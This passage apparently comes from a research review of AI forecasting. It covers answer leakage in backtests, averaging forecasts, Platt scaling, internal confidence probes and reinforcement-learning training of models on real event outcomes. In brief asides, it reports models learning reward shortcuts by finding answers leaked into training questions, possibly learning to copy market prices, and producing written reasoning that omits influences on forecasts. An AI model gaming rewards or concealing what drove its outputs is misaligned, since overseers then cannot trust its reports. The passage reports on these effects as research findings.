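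The same difficulty affects a result about capability. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 models, without search, on events from the prediction site Manifold Markets. On 208 questions, the average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of ten commercial models. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the gap was only 8.9%. Douven attributes the larger gap to leaked answers, but most of the commercial models also had later cutoffs and so legitimately knew more about the background to the earlier questions. On the 94 later questions, both groups did worse than always answering 50%, with scores of 0.312 for the commercial models and 0.340 for the small ones. These scores show that neither group could forecast the events without news, so the small gap is not evidence that capability stops mattering once models can search.

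Leakage weakens several published claims of human-level forecasting. In 2024, Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for their system on 177 old Metaculus questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. Halawi informally tested the system on other questions and could not reproduce the result. The system may have seen some answers to the original questions because of confusion about the model's knowledge cutoff and wrongly dated search results.

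The claim that the AIA Forecaster matches superforecasters has better support. The system scored 0.1076 on ForecastBench's July 2024 questions, against 0.1110 for the superforecasters. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of its search results contained information from after the forecast date. When they removed every response that an automatic checker had flagged for this, the score of a simplified version changed by only 0.0002. This check would not detect a search ranking that favours pages because of what happened later.

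Even with Murphy's safeguards, a similar share of the results BLF read, 1.5%, were suspect. Paleka and colleagues regard a model's release date as the only firm limit on what it can know. BLF's test is not fully secure by that standard, because Gemini 3.1 Pro has a stated cutoff of January 2025 but Google released it in early 2026, after the forecast dates.

Live tests avoid all these problems, but researchers have to wait for results. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 in its live test, slightly better than the market's 0.111, but 64 markets were too few to show a real difference. On ForecastBench's live leaderboard, the best AI systems were still 0.017 behind the superforecasters in January 2026, two months after Alur and colleagues claimed their system matched them. Their system may have been better than the leaderboard entries, but a backtest can't establish that.

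### Why averaging helps only when errors differ

Suppose two events both happen. Models X and Y both give them probabilities of 90% and 50%, and model Z gives 50% and 90%. Each model alone has a Brier score of $(0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13$. Averaging X and Y changes nothing, because their errors are identical. Averaging X and Z gives 70% for both events and a score of 0.09.

The improvement of 0.04 is the squared distance of each forecast from the average, $0.2^2$. For any number $B$ of forecasts $p_b$ with average $\bar p$,

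$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(p_b - y)^2 - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(p_b - \bar p)^2$$

The average is therefore always at least as accurate as its typical member, but it can be less accurate than its best one. Adding a bad forecaster increases the spread of the forecasts but can still make the average worse.

Repeated runs of one system differ enough for averaging to help. Averaging ten runs of the AIA Forecaster with search improved its score to 0.1140, from 0.1182 for a single run. In a test on other questions, most of the gain came from the first five runs. Averaging can cancel errors that occur in only some runs, such as a search missing an important article, but not errors that the model makes every time.

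Models from different companies share many errors as well. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If $n$ equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation $r$, their average is worth

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, and adding more equally correlated models could never raise this above $1/0.77 \approx 1.3$. This calculation probably understates how much the models differ. When something happens that nobody could have foreseen, every forecaster's error moves in the same direction, so errors would be correlated even without a shared flaw in the models.

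These results favour adding a model that makes different mistakes, even if it is not the most accurate one. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and found that Grok 4 was only the third most accurate but the hardest to replace in a team. On 1,610 questions about heavily traded markets, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111, where lower is better, but a weighted average of the two with about one third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster scored 0.106.

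More elaborate ways of combining forecasts have had mixed results. Alur and colleagues had a model read ten forecasts and their reasoning, then give its own probability. It scored 0.1168, worse than the simple mean, partly because it gave too much weight to outliers. A *supervisor* that looked for disagreements, ran new searches to settle them and changed the mean only when highly confident scored 0.1125. Murphy tried a method based on this supervisor in preliminary tests and found it worse than a simple mean. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that discussion between models improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model.

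A program can also learn from past questions how much weight to give each model. Douven's best learned combination scored 0.241 on the 94 later questions, compared with 0.313 for a plain average. This combination tended to give more weight to models with unusual errors than to accurate ones. However, 0.241 is barely better than always answering 50%, so much of the gain may come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme. One formula that used only two of the models scored 0.243, and it can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%.

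### Platt scaling

Platt scaling changes probabilities without any new information about the event. It multiplies the log-odds of a forecast $p$ by a constant $a$ and adds a constant $b$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

If $b$ is 0, forecasts move away from 50% when $a$ is above 1 and towards 50% when $a$ is below 1. Researchers usually fit both constants to past forecasts and outcomes.

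Alur and colleagues set $b$ to 0 and took $a = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ from earlier research, to avoid tuning it to their own test. A forecast of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Raising 4 to the power 1.73 gives odds of about 11 to 1, or 91.7%. If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.040 to 0.007. If it doesn't, the error rises from 0.64 to 0.84. The correction therefore improves the average score only if events forecast at 80% happen more than about 86% of the time.

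This was true often enough for the AIA Forecaster's score to improve from 0.1140 to 0.1076, although part of that gain may be due to the supervisor, since 0.1076 is also the published score of the full system. Constants fitted to a different set of questions gave a smaller improvement, to 0.1104. Metaculus recalibrated bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 and improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. For comparison, the best models on ForecastBench had been improving by about 0.016 a year.

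The win over the human crowd that Phan and colleagues reported also depended on Platt scaling, which improved their system's score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. The crowd scored 0.0952, but they did not correct its forecasts in the same way. Alur and colleagues made the fairer comparison by trying a range of corrections on the superforecasters' forecasts. Their system stayed slightly ahead even when the superforecasters had the correction that helped them most.

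Other systems gain little from recalibration. Murphy found no clear improvement for BLF with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Cassi does not recalibrate. Models also err in different directions. Alur and colleagues found that their models hedged too much, which they attribute to training on human feedback, while many models in other studies were overconfident. Averaging can also cause hedging, because forecasters who each have different evidence that an event will happen would be more confident if they pooled it. A correction that helps one system could harm another, so developers have to test it on their own system's forecasts.

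### Confidence read from inside the model

In experiments published in July 2026 by the companies Goodfire and Eternis, Sarfati and colleagues bypassed a model's stated probability instead of adjusting it. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that Eternis had already trained to forecast. It answers open questions, such as which court will hold a hearing, and states a probability that its answer is right. Most prompts include several news articles.

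The researchers froze the model and trained a probe to estimate from the model's internal activity whether an answer would prove correct. They tested the probe on 3,020 forecasts for 302 new questions. They then repeated the experiment with two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, training each probe on about 12,000 forecasts.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
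|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The probe was better calibrated than the stated confidence in all three models. When Eternis-Forecaster's stated confidence was about 93%, its answers were right only 70% of the time. The probe's advantage also held on sports and news questions from other sources, but was smaller. On the news questions, calibration error was 0.140 for the probe and 0.178 for the stated confidence.

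Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence comes less from a model's poor knowledge of its own accuracy than from how it reports its confidence. For Eternis-Forecaster, the evidence for this is limited. The probe was no better than the stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, so its only advantage was better calibration. It had been trained on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, while the stated confidence had not been adjusted using those outcomes. Adjusting it with a Platt curve fitted to the same outcomes might have worked just as well. In a separate test on mathematics problems, with a model trained for calibration, recalibrated stated confidence had a lower calibration error (0.125) than the probe (0.143).

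The evidence of hidden knowledge is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air. Its probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence did, and applying a correction curve to the stated confidence could not have produced that improvement. The advantage remained after the researchers removed cases in which the written reasoning had already revealed a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage that remained after a similar check could be due to chance.

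The written reasoning also leaves out some of what influences a forecast. The researchers removed one news article at a time from Eternis-Forecaster's prompts. In 460 cases this changed the stated probability by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of those cases the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs. A user who read the reasoning to find out which evidence mattered would have missed the influence of those articles.

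### What the model knows and what it reports

The experiments show both an information gap and a reporting gap, and their relative size depends on the model and the question. Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score gives a rough idea of how much poor reporting worsens the score. Its reliability term is at least the square of the ECE, so it is at least 0.08 for GLM-4.7-Flash but could be as low as 0.009 for Eternis-Forecaster, whose Brier score is about 0.2. The reporting gap is much larger in GLM-4.7-Flash, a general model, than in Eternis-Forecaster, which was trained to forecast, although the two worked from different sets of articles.

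On older questions, search improved the AIA Forecaster's Brier score by 0.009, and recalibration improved it by up to 0.006. In the live test, search improved the score by 0.26, which is more than any recalibration could have achieved. The system scored 0.361 without search, and when forecasts contain no information about the outcomes, even perfect recalibration can only lower the score to the uncertainty term, which is at most 0.25.

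More reasoning does not make up for missing evidence either. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86–94% of the time when the articles in the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and 26–33% when they did not. Some of this gap may arise because easy questions get more news coverage. Sarfati and colleagues also had a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the model answer without reasoning first. On 67% of questions it gave the same answer as it usually did after reasoning, with almost the same confidence, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the correct one was usually not among those the model rated as likely.

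## Experiments that train models to forecast

Since 2025, several teams have trained open models on real events and their outcomes, whereas the experiments in the previous section did not change the model's weights. Most of these teams used the same basic method.

### The recipe

The researchers start with a model whose training ended on a known date and collect questions about later events. They know the answers but the model doesn't, so they can score its forecasts without waiting months. Some questions come from prediction markets. For others, a language model reads a news article and writes a question that the article answers, such as whether US consumer prices in March 2026 would be at least 4% higher than a year earlier.

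Each question has a forecast date before the outcome. The model either receives news published up to that date or searches an archive that excludes anything later. It makes 4 to 16 separate attempts at each question, each time reasoning from scratch and stating a probability.

Suppose four attempts at a question give forecasts of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. With the negative Brier score as the reward, they earn −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, an average of −0.30. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the reasoning behind the two above-average attempts, 60% and 80%, more likely. When a similar event doesn't happen, it makes the reasoning behind lower forecasts more likely. If such events happen 70% of the time, the two effects balance at forecasts of 70% over many questions. Dividing by the rewards' spread can push forecasts to extremes, and most teams leave that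 step out.

A single outcome is a noisy signal. If an event with a 30% chance happens, the reward favours the attempt that gave it the highest probability, and only other, similar events can correct this. Levy (2025) measured the effect of this noise in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In some runs, the reward compared the model's answer with the right one. In others, it compared the model's answer with a random outcome of 0 or 100, where the right answer set the percentage chance of drawing 100. After 512 problems, the model got about 75% right when rewarded against the right answers and 65% when rewarded against the random outcomes. The second score was slightly below the 67.5% or so it got when rewarded only for using the correct format.

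Levy therefore used market prices instead of outcomes. The training questions were the 512 most heavily traded on the prediction market Polymarket, each with a short news summary, and the reward measured how closely the forecast matched the price. Lower scores on this measure are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.69. Training improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 1.66 to 0.42, a 3-billion-parameter model from 0.98 to 0.31, and a 7-billion-parameter model from 1.00 to 0.41. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored 0.62.

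All three small models started out worse than a constant forecast of 50%, so much of their improvement must have come from making fewer confident errors. Their size made no difference after training, which Levy attributes to the short summaries. With longer summaries, Sonnet improved much more than the trained models did. The scores measure agreement with traders rather than with actual outcomes. When Levy used real outcomes as the reward, the models, including one with 14 billion parameters, learned to answer 50% every time. Levy has since acknowledged that the algorithm's division by spread weakens the results on training with outcomes.

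### A 14-billion-parameter model against o1

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) successfully trained a model on real outcomes by using many more of them. They trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 Polymarket questions with news headlines, and in a second experiment added 100,000 questions generated by Lightning Rod, the company where most of the team works. They used each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes led the model to memorise outcomes. They tested on 1,265 Polymarket questions with forecast dates after every training question had resolved.

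| Forecaster | Brier | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, untrained | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Same model trained, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model's lead over o1 was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the comparison appears to favour the trained model because its score combines seven forecasts, which usually improves a Brier score by itself. A version trained on only the first 10,000 questions scored 0.199, so about two thirds of the gain came before the team added more data and combined forecasts.

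The market remained far more accurate than any model, but the forecasts might still have contained information that the price lacked. In a simulation that bet one share on every question, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39, after costs of one cent per trade.

Training also caused problems, both with and without the division by spread. With it, 39% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without it, only 8% did, but the model began to mix Chinese with English and write broken sentences. A Brier reward depends only on the final number, so it doesn't penalize nonsense in the text before it. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish and missing explanations, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

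### Rewarding a guess on a hard question

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models mainly on open questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. These are harder to get right by luck than yes/no questions. The model gives one answer and estimates the probability that it is right.

They first tried RLCR's reward, which is correctness minus a Brier penalty. If a model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $p$ as its confidence, its expected reward is $p^2$. On a hard question where the best guess has a 10% chance, the expected reward is only 0.01, while giving up with 0% confidence earns 0. Looking for a plausible answer therefore adds little reward, and after training the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

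Chandak's group then counted correctness twice:

$$R = 2y - (q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. The extra term doesn't depend on $q$, so honest confidence is still optimal, but the expected reward becomes $p + p^2$. The 10% guess is now worth 0.11, eleven times as much as before. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy rose with no loss in the Brier-based score. Rewarding correctness alone gave such poor confidence that the model scored worse than if it had always stated 0%.

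The final model, OpenForecaster 8B, was trained from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. On 302 open-ended questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier-based score than gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model about fifteen times its size. It was also more accurate than Qwen3-235B, though slightly less accurate than some other large models. For each question, all the models were given the same five news excerpts, dated at least a month before the outcome. On 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, gpt-oss-120b was clearly better, so how the small model compared with larger ones depended on the type of question.

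Calibration also improved on SimpleQA's factual questions, MMLU-Pro and a set of graduate-level science questions, none of which involve forecasting. Training on forecasts therefore seems to change how a model reports confidence in general. However, a model that just became less confident about everything would show some of this improvement too, because most models are overconfident on such tests.

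The model's forecasts also became more consistent with one another, but it is unclear by how much. One measure of contradiction fell by 44% and another by 19% according to the paper's main text, but by 15% and 4% according to its detailed table. In that table, the probabilities the model gave to an event and its opposite became less consistent after training.

### What makes a useful training question

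Writing the questions is a large part of the work of training a model to forecast. Chandak and colleagues began with 248,000 news articles, from which one language model wrote 745,000 questions. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer, and picked the best remaining question from each article. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their own text, so the second model rewrote them, and the team then searched for and removed any that still revealed it. After the team also dropped questions with numeric answers and questions about older events, 52,183 were left, 7% of the original number.

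They tested whether filtering the questions mattered by training Qwen3-8B on different versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. A later version of the paper, *Curating the Future*, explains that models learn shortcuts from flaws in such questions. For example, a model can earn high rewards by finding the answer in the question, which doesn't help when the question doesn't contain it. Training on 30,000 questions with only the leaked answers removed improved the model, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more.

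The format of the training questions also affected the results. In an experiment with 20,000 questions per run, training on open-ended questions raised the Brier-based score on open-ended forecasts from −0.009 to 0.086 (higher is better), while training on yes/no questions raised it only to 0.004. But training on open-ended questions alone did not improve yes/no forecasts on Metaculus. Training on a mixture improved both kinds of forecast, so the final training run included 2,000 yes/no questions.

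Training data of this kind also goes out of date, because newer models are trained on news that already contains the answers. Replacing it need not be expensive for small models. Creating the questions cost about $3,000, and the final training run took roughly 1,000 hours on H100 graphics chips.

### Training on top of a research system

In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026), the forecasting company Mantic describes the results of training gpt-oss-120b to work within the research system the company had already used in tournaments. In this system, agents search for evidence and summarise it. The forecasting model then describes several scenarios for when the event might happen, and a tool turns them into a probability that it happens by the question's deadline. Mantic trained only the forecasting model, on about 10,000 yes/no questions with stored research.

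The test used a Metaculus score that gives 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro and the other leading models in the comparison. Because the score is logarithmic, this gain means the probability the model typically gave the actual outcome rose from 65% to 69%. A forecaster who always answered 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

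Without the research and the tool, training added only 3 points, and the trained model never did as well as the untrained model did with them. Mantic suggests that the research and the tool also make training more effective.

Leaked answers could also explain some of the improvement. The test questions came from April to June 2025, but the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025. A training question from the autumn of 2025, or the news summary attached to it, could reveal how a test question from the spring had turned out. The leading models in the comparison could not have benefited from such leaks, because their knowledge ended before the tournament began. Training without research also involved no news summaries, so leaks through the summaries could explain part of the difference between the 3-point gain and the 7-point gain.

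### AlphaBet: training the search as well as the forecast

In Mantic's system, training could not improve the choice of evidence, because other agents had already gathered it. Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet to search for evidence as well as to forecast. For each forecast, the model could search a news archive, open articles and run short Python programs. The training data were 1,028 Polymarket events. Their forecast dates ran from August 2025 to February 2026, after the release of the base model, GLM-4.5-Air. The model forecast each event on several dates, which produced 3,965 training tasks, and each forecast received its own Brier reward.

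This design can improve both parts of a forecaster's shortfall, the information gap and the reporting gap. Let $q$ be the best forecast possible from everything published by the forecast date, $q^H$ the best forecast possible from the evidence the model found, and $p$ the forecast it stated. For the Brier score, the expected shortfall is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert q-p\rVert^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert q-q^H\rVert^2}_{\text{information gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert q^H-p\rVert^2}_{\text{reporting gap}}$$

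Suppose a model finds the same articles in two equally likely situations. The full record implies an 80% chance of the event in one and a 40% chance in the other. The best forecast from the articles alone is therefore 60%, but the model forecasts 90%. Counting only the probability of "yes", the information gap is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, because 60% is 20 points from both 80% and 40%. The reporting gap, between 60% and 90%, is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The two gaps add up to 0.13, which is also the average of the 90% forecast's squared errors, $0.1^2$ and $0.5^2$.

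Ye and colleagues tested the trained model on 230 later events from Forecast-Dojo, a collection of prediction-market questions with dated news, and on 343 questions from another benchmark, FutureX. All the events fell between March and early June 2026. Most questions had more than two possible outcomes, and the Brier score again runs from 0 to 2.

| Forecaster | Accuracy, Forecast-Dojo | Brier, Forecast-Dojo | Brier, FutureX |
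|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| GLM-4.5-Air with the BLF scaffold | 45.8% | 0.671 | 0.592 |
| GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's training | 42.8% | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| GLM-4.5-Air with AlphaBet's training | 50.5% | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 0.497 |

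AlphaBet's training improved GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score on Forecast-Dojo by 0.105, which closed almost the whole gap with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that used the same search tools but didn't have this training. On FutureX, it closed about three quarters of the gap. The 95% intervals are wide, from about 0.57 to 0.68 on Forecast-Dojo for both the trained GLM-4.5-Air and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so either model could be moderately better than the other.

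Without any change to the model's weights, BLF, the scaffold that keeps a written summary of the model's view, achieved more than half of AlphaBet's gain on Forecast-Dojo but less than a quarter of it on FutureX. The scoring slightly favoured BLF, because the researchers scored the average of its four forecasts but scored the other systems' forecasts individually. They did not report results for BLF combined with AlphaBet's training. They trained a version of AlphaBet that carried a notebook from one forecast date to the next, but it did no better than the version without one.

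OpenForecaster's training method did poorly on Forecast-Dojo, but this is weak evidence about the original 8-billion-parameter model because Ye's group reproduced the method on a different model, GLM-4.5-Air. They trained it on newly generated questions, each with a fixed set of articles, but in the test it had to find its own evidence. It used the tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. It also gave a probability for only one outcome, and the researchers divided the remainder equally among the others, which put it at a disadvantage on questions with many plausible outcomes.

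A model trained to forecast the same event on several dates scored 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a version trained on one date per event (lower is better). The benefit was largest for forecasts more than two weeks ahead, at 0.072, and only 0.017 for those within three days. The multi-date version also had almost four times as many distinct training tasks, so some of its advantage may come from more varied data.

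The market's forecasts were still much better. Before training, GLM-4.5-Air typically gave the actual outcome about half the probability that the market gave it on the same date. After training, it gave about two thirds of the market's probability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about 70% of it.

### Better search or better use of the evidence

To separate the two gaps, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air had found before and after training. They then had four models forecast from each set without tools. The table shows Brier scores on Forecast-Dojo.

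| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air with AlphaBet's training | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Every model did better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016, so AlphaBet's searches had become more useful in general, not just to the model that ran them. Most of the improvement, however, came from a change in how the model used the articles. Given the same evidence, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, roughly four fifths of the total improvement in this test.

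That total improvement, from 0.702 to 0.628, is smaller than the 0.105 in the main results. The untrained model scored 0.731 when it researched and forecast in one session, but 0.702 when it only had to read the articles it had found. The trained model scored about the same both ways. Training may have made the model better at finishing a long research session with a sensible forecast. The scoring may also explain part of the difference, because an unusable answer counted as the worst possible forecast in the main test but as a forecast giving every outcome the same probability in this one.

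The reporting gap includes every step between reading the evidence and stating a probability, so the 0.06 improvement is not purely in calibration. More than half of it, 0.035, appeared even when the models had no articles. Without articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than giving every outcome the same probability. Training brought the score to 0.765, about level with that baseline, mostly by reducing unfounded confidence. The remaining 0.025 or so appeared only when the models had evidence to interpret.

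Accuracy, the share of forecasts in which the actual outcome ranked first, rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. This is further evidence of a gain in skill. Reduced overconfidence can't explain the rise, because making every forecast less extreme would leave the ranking unchanged.

### How much a correction curve could have done

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, on yes/no questions, that gives more weight to calibration. The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions with news summaries and tested it on 965 others. They repeated the training with five strictly proper rewards, keeping the data and settings the same. Two of the rewards came from the beta family of scores, which can give extra weight to errors in a chosen part of the probability range.

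| Reward in training | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta, extra weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta, extra weight near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

AUROC here measures how well the model's probabilities separate events that happened from events that didn't. Training with the Brier reward halved the calibration error but raised AUROC only from 0.725 to 0.751. The model became much better at getting the general level of its probabilities right, but only slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

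Only 28.5% of the test events happened, and always forecasting 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model beat that by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model by 0.039, so training more than doubled the advantage over a constant forecast. But the trained models also gave low probabilities far more often than the untrained one, having learned, among other things, that most events in such questions do not happen. A correction curve fitted to the same 7,076 outcomes could have adjusted the untrained model's forecasts for this without any training. The main comparison includes no such curve, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement needed reinforcement learning.

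The researchers also used a statistical model to divide the gains into three parts: less *bias* (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), more *information* (variation that tracks what happens) and less *noise* (variation that doesn't). The Brier-trained model's largest gain came from more information, and hardly any came from less noise. The log-trained model had an almost identical Brier score, but a comparatively large part of its gain came from less noise, which a developer can also achieve by averaging several forecasts. This contrast remained when the team repeated both runs with three random seeds, but small differences in overall scores did not. The choice among proper rewards can therefore affect whether a model's forecasts become more informative or mainly less noisy.

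### Does training still help the strongest models?

None of these experiments trained a leading commercial model. The largest base models had between 106 and 120 billion parameters, and all were weaker forecasters than the best models available at the time. Among the models tested, the benefit of training does not clearly shrink as model size increases. The 14-billion-parameter model in the 2025 experiment improved its Brier score by about 12%, and gpt-oss-120b improved by about 11% in 2026. However, the two experiments used different questions, and the smaller model's gain includes the effect of combining seven forecasts.

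The AlphaBet experiment suggests that a strong enough general model can use evidence better than a weaker model trained to forecast. Given the same articles, GPT-5.6 Terra, which the researchers had not trained to forecast, scored 0.612, better than the trained GLM-4.5-Air's 0.628. Some of this advantage may come from more recent knowledge, since Terra's training data ran to February 2026, just before the test events, and Terra was also the best of the four models without articles. Levy found that Sonnet gained more from longer summaries, which also suggests that general capability matters more when there is more evidence to weigh.

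But Terra also did better, by 0.011, with the articles that AlphaBet found after its training. A developer could therefore use a smaller trained model to search and a stronger general model to forecast.

Trained models can also improve a combined forecast by making different mistakes from the other models in it. Mantic looked for the best combination of five forecasts from several models and chose two from its trained gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Removing the trained model reduced accuracy more than removing any other model except Grok 4, even though the trained model by itself was only marginally more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro. Mantic appears to have chosen this combination using the test questions themselves, which would exaggerate the combination's advantage.

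These results show that training can make a weaker model competitive with a stronger one, but not whether the same training would improve the stronger model as much. Mantic has named Kimi K2.5, a larger open model, as a possible next model to train.

### Learning from events that have not happened yet

Almost all of these results are backtests, although some guard better than others against leaked information about the outcomes. Ye's group tested on events later than all of their training data and used stored copies of articles that nobody could have updated afterwards. Chandak's group also used stored articles and excluded anything from the month before the outcome. Mantic cites live tournament results, but these came from systems without the trained model, so they do not help to confirm its backtest.

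*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by training on live events. Each evening the system generated 500 yes/no questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas would have a high of 84–85°F. The models searched the web and made forecasts, and the system stored each attempt. The following evening it looked up the outcomes, calculated the Brier rewards and updated the models' weights. The researchers discarded the questions that had no available answer by then, about 36% of the total.

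One experiment trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days and saved a copy of each after every day. All the copies then answered the same 500 new questions on one day. Later copies generally had better accuracy, Brier scores and calibration. The trained models also did better on a separate five-day live test, which had at most 50 questions a day, including multiple-choice and numeric ones. In some cases they beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

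This is good evidence that training on outcomes can improve real forecasts. It is weaker evidence of better judgement, because the models could look up prediction markets and betting odds. A model that learned to find a market price and repeat it would improve on all three measures. Many of the questions may also have been easy to forecast from simple base rates, since the temperature will usually fall outside a given two-degree range.

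The training also covered only events one day ahead. Developers who trained a model on live three-month forecasts would have to wait three months for the first rewards, and by then they might have a newer base model.

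## Decision advice: tests of judgement and trials with people

Most of the forecasts so far concern a single event, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates. Someone choosing between two treatments or two business plans needs more than that. They need to know how the outcome would differ between the options, and how much that difference matters to them. In decision theory, the best option is the action $a$ with the highest value of

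$$\sum_o P(o \mid \text{do}(a))\,U(o)$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes and $U(o)$ is how much the person values each one. The term $\text{do}(a)$ means that the person takes the action, which is different from observing that people like them have taken it.

An adviser can get the probabilities right and still give bad advice by assuming the wrong utility function $U$. A singer with throat cancer might reasonably refuse the operation with the best survival rate because it could damage their voice. The person seeking advice also has to describe their situation, understand the answer and act on it, and only a trial with people can test whether they do.

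### Conditional and causal forecasts

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if a second happens, while a *causal forecast* estimates how much the second event would change the first. The two forecasts can point in opposite directions.

Suppose 100 firms are in trouble and 100 are healthy. Hiring a consultant halves a firm's risk of failure, from 40% to 20% for troubled firms and from 4% to 2% for healthy ones. Eighty of the troubled firms hire the consultant, but only 20 of the healthy ones do. Of the firms that hire, 16.4% fail, compared with 11.2% of those that don't. A perfect conditional forecast would therefore show a higher risk of failure for firms that hire the consultant, and a manager who took it as advice would turn down useful help.

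One remedy Alexander describes is to condition on more variables. For example, among troubled firms alone, 20% fail with the consultant and 40% fail without. Forecasting a thousand such combinations would exhaust people, but a model can do it easily. At least one company tries something like this, though no studies show how well it works.

Several forecasting companies already offer conditional forecasts. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood the concept. Alexander, writing in November 2026, consulted experts who expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters.

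The institute's newer results come from the simulated-world version of ForecastBench. Lee and colleagues asked 24 models for the probability of an event in a strategy game, then revealed a true fact about the game's future and asked again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they often revised them by the wrong amount, and on average the revised forecasts were no better than the originals.

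More capable models did somewhat better on the second forecast, with a correlation of 0.38 between performance and the Epoch Capabilities Index. But most of the models' error came from a poor starting probability rather than from how they updated on the new fact. Their average squared error was 0.119, while a forecaster who knew the event's true overall probability and ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether capability improves conditional reasoning.

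The same team used its simulated epidemics to test causal forecasts. The models forecast new infections after being told that 25%, 50% or 90% of people would receive a vaccine on day 21. More capable models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.67 across 23 models, and every model beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. The correlation was 0.75 without a vaccine, so the strongest models may have been better at forecasting epidemics in general rather than at predicting the vaccine's effect.

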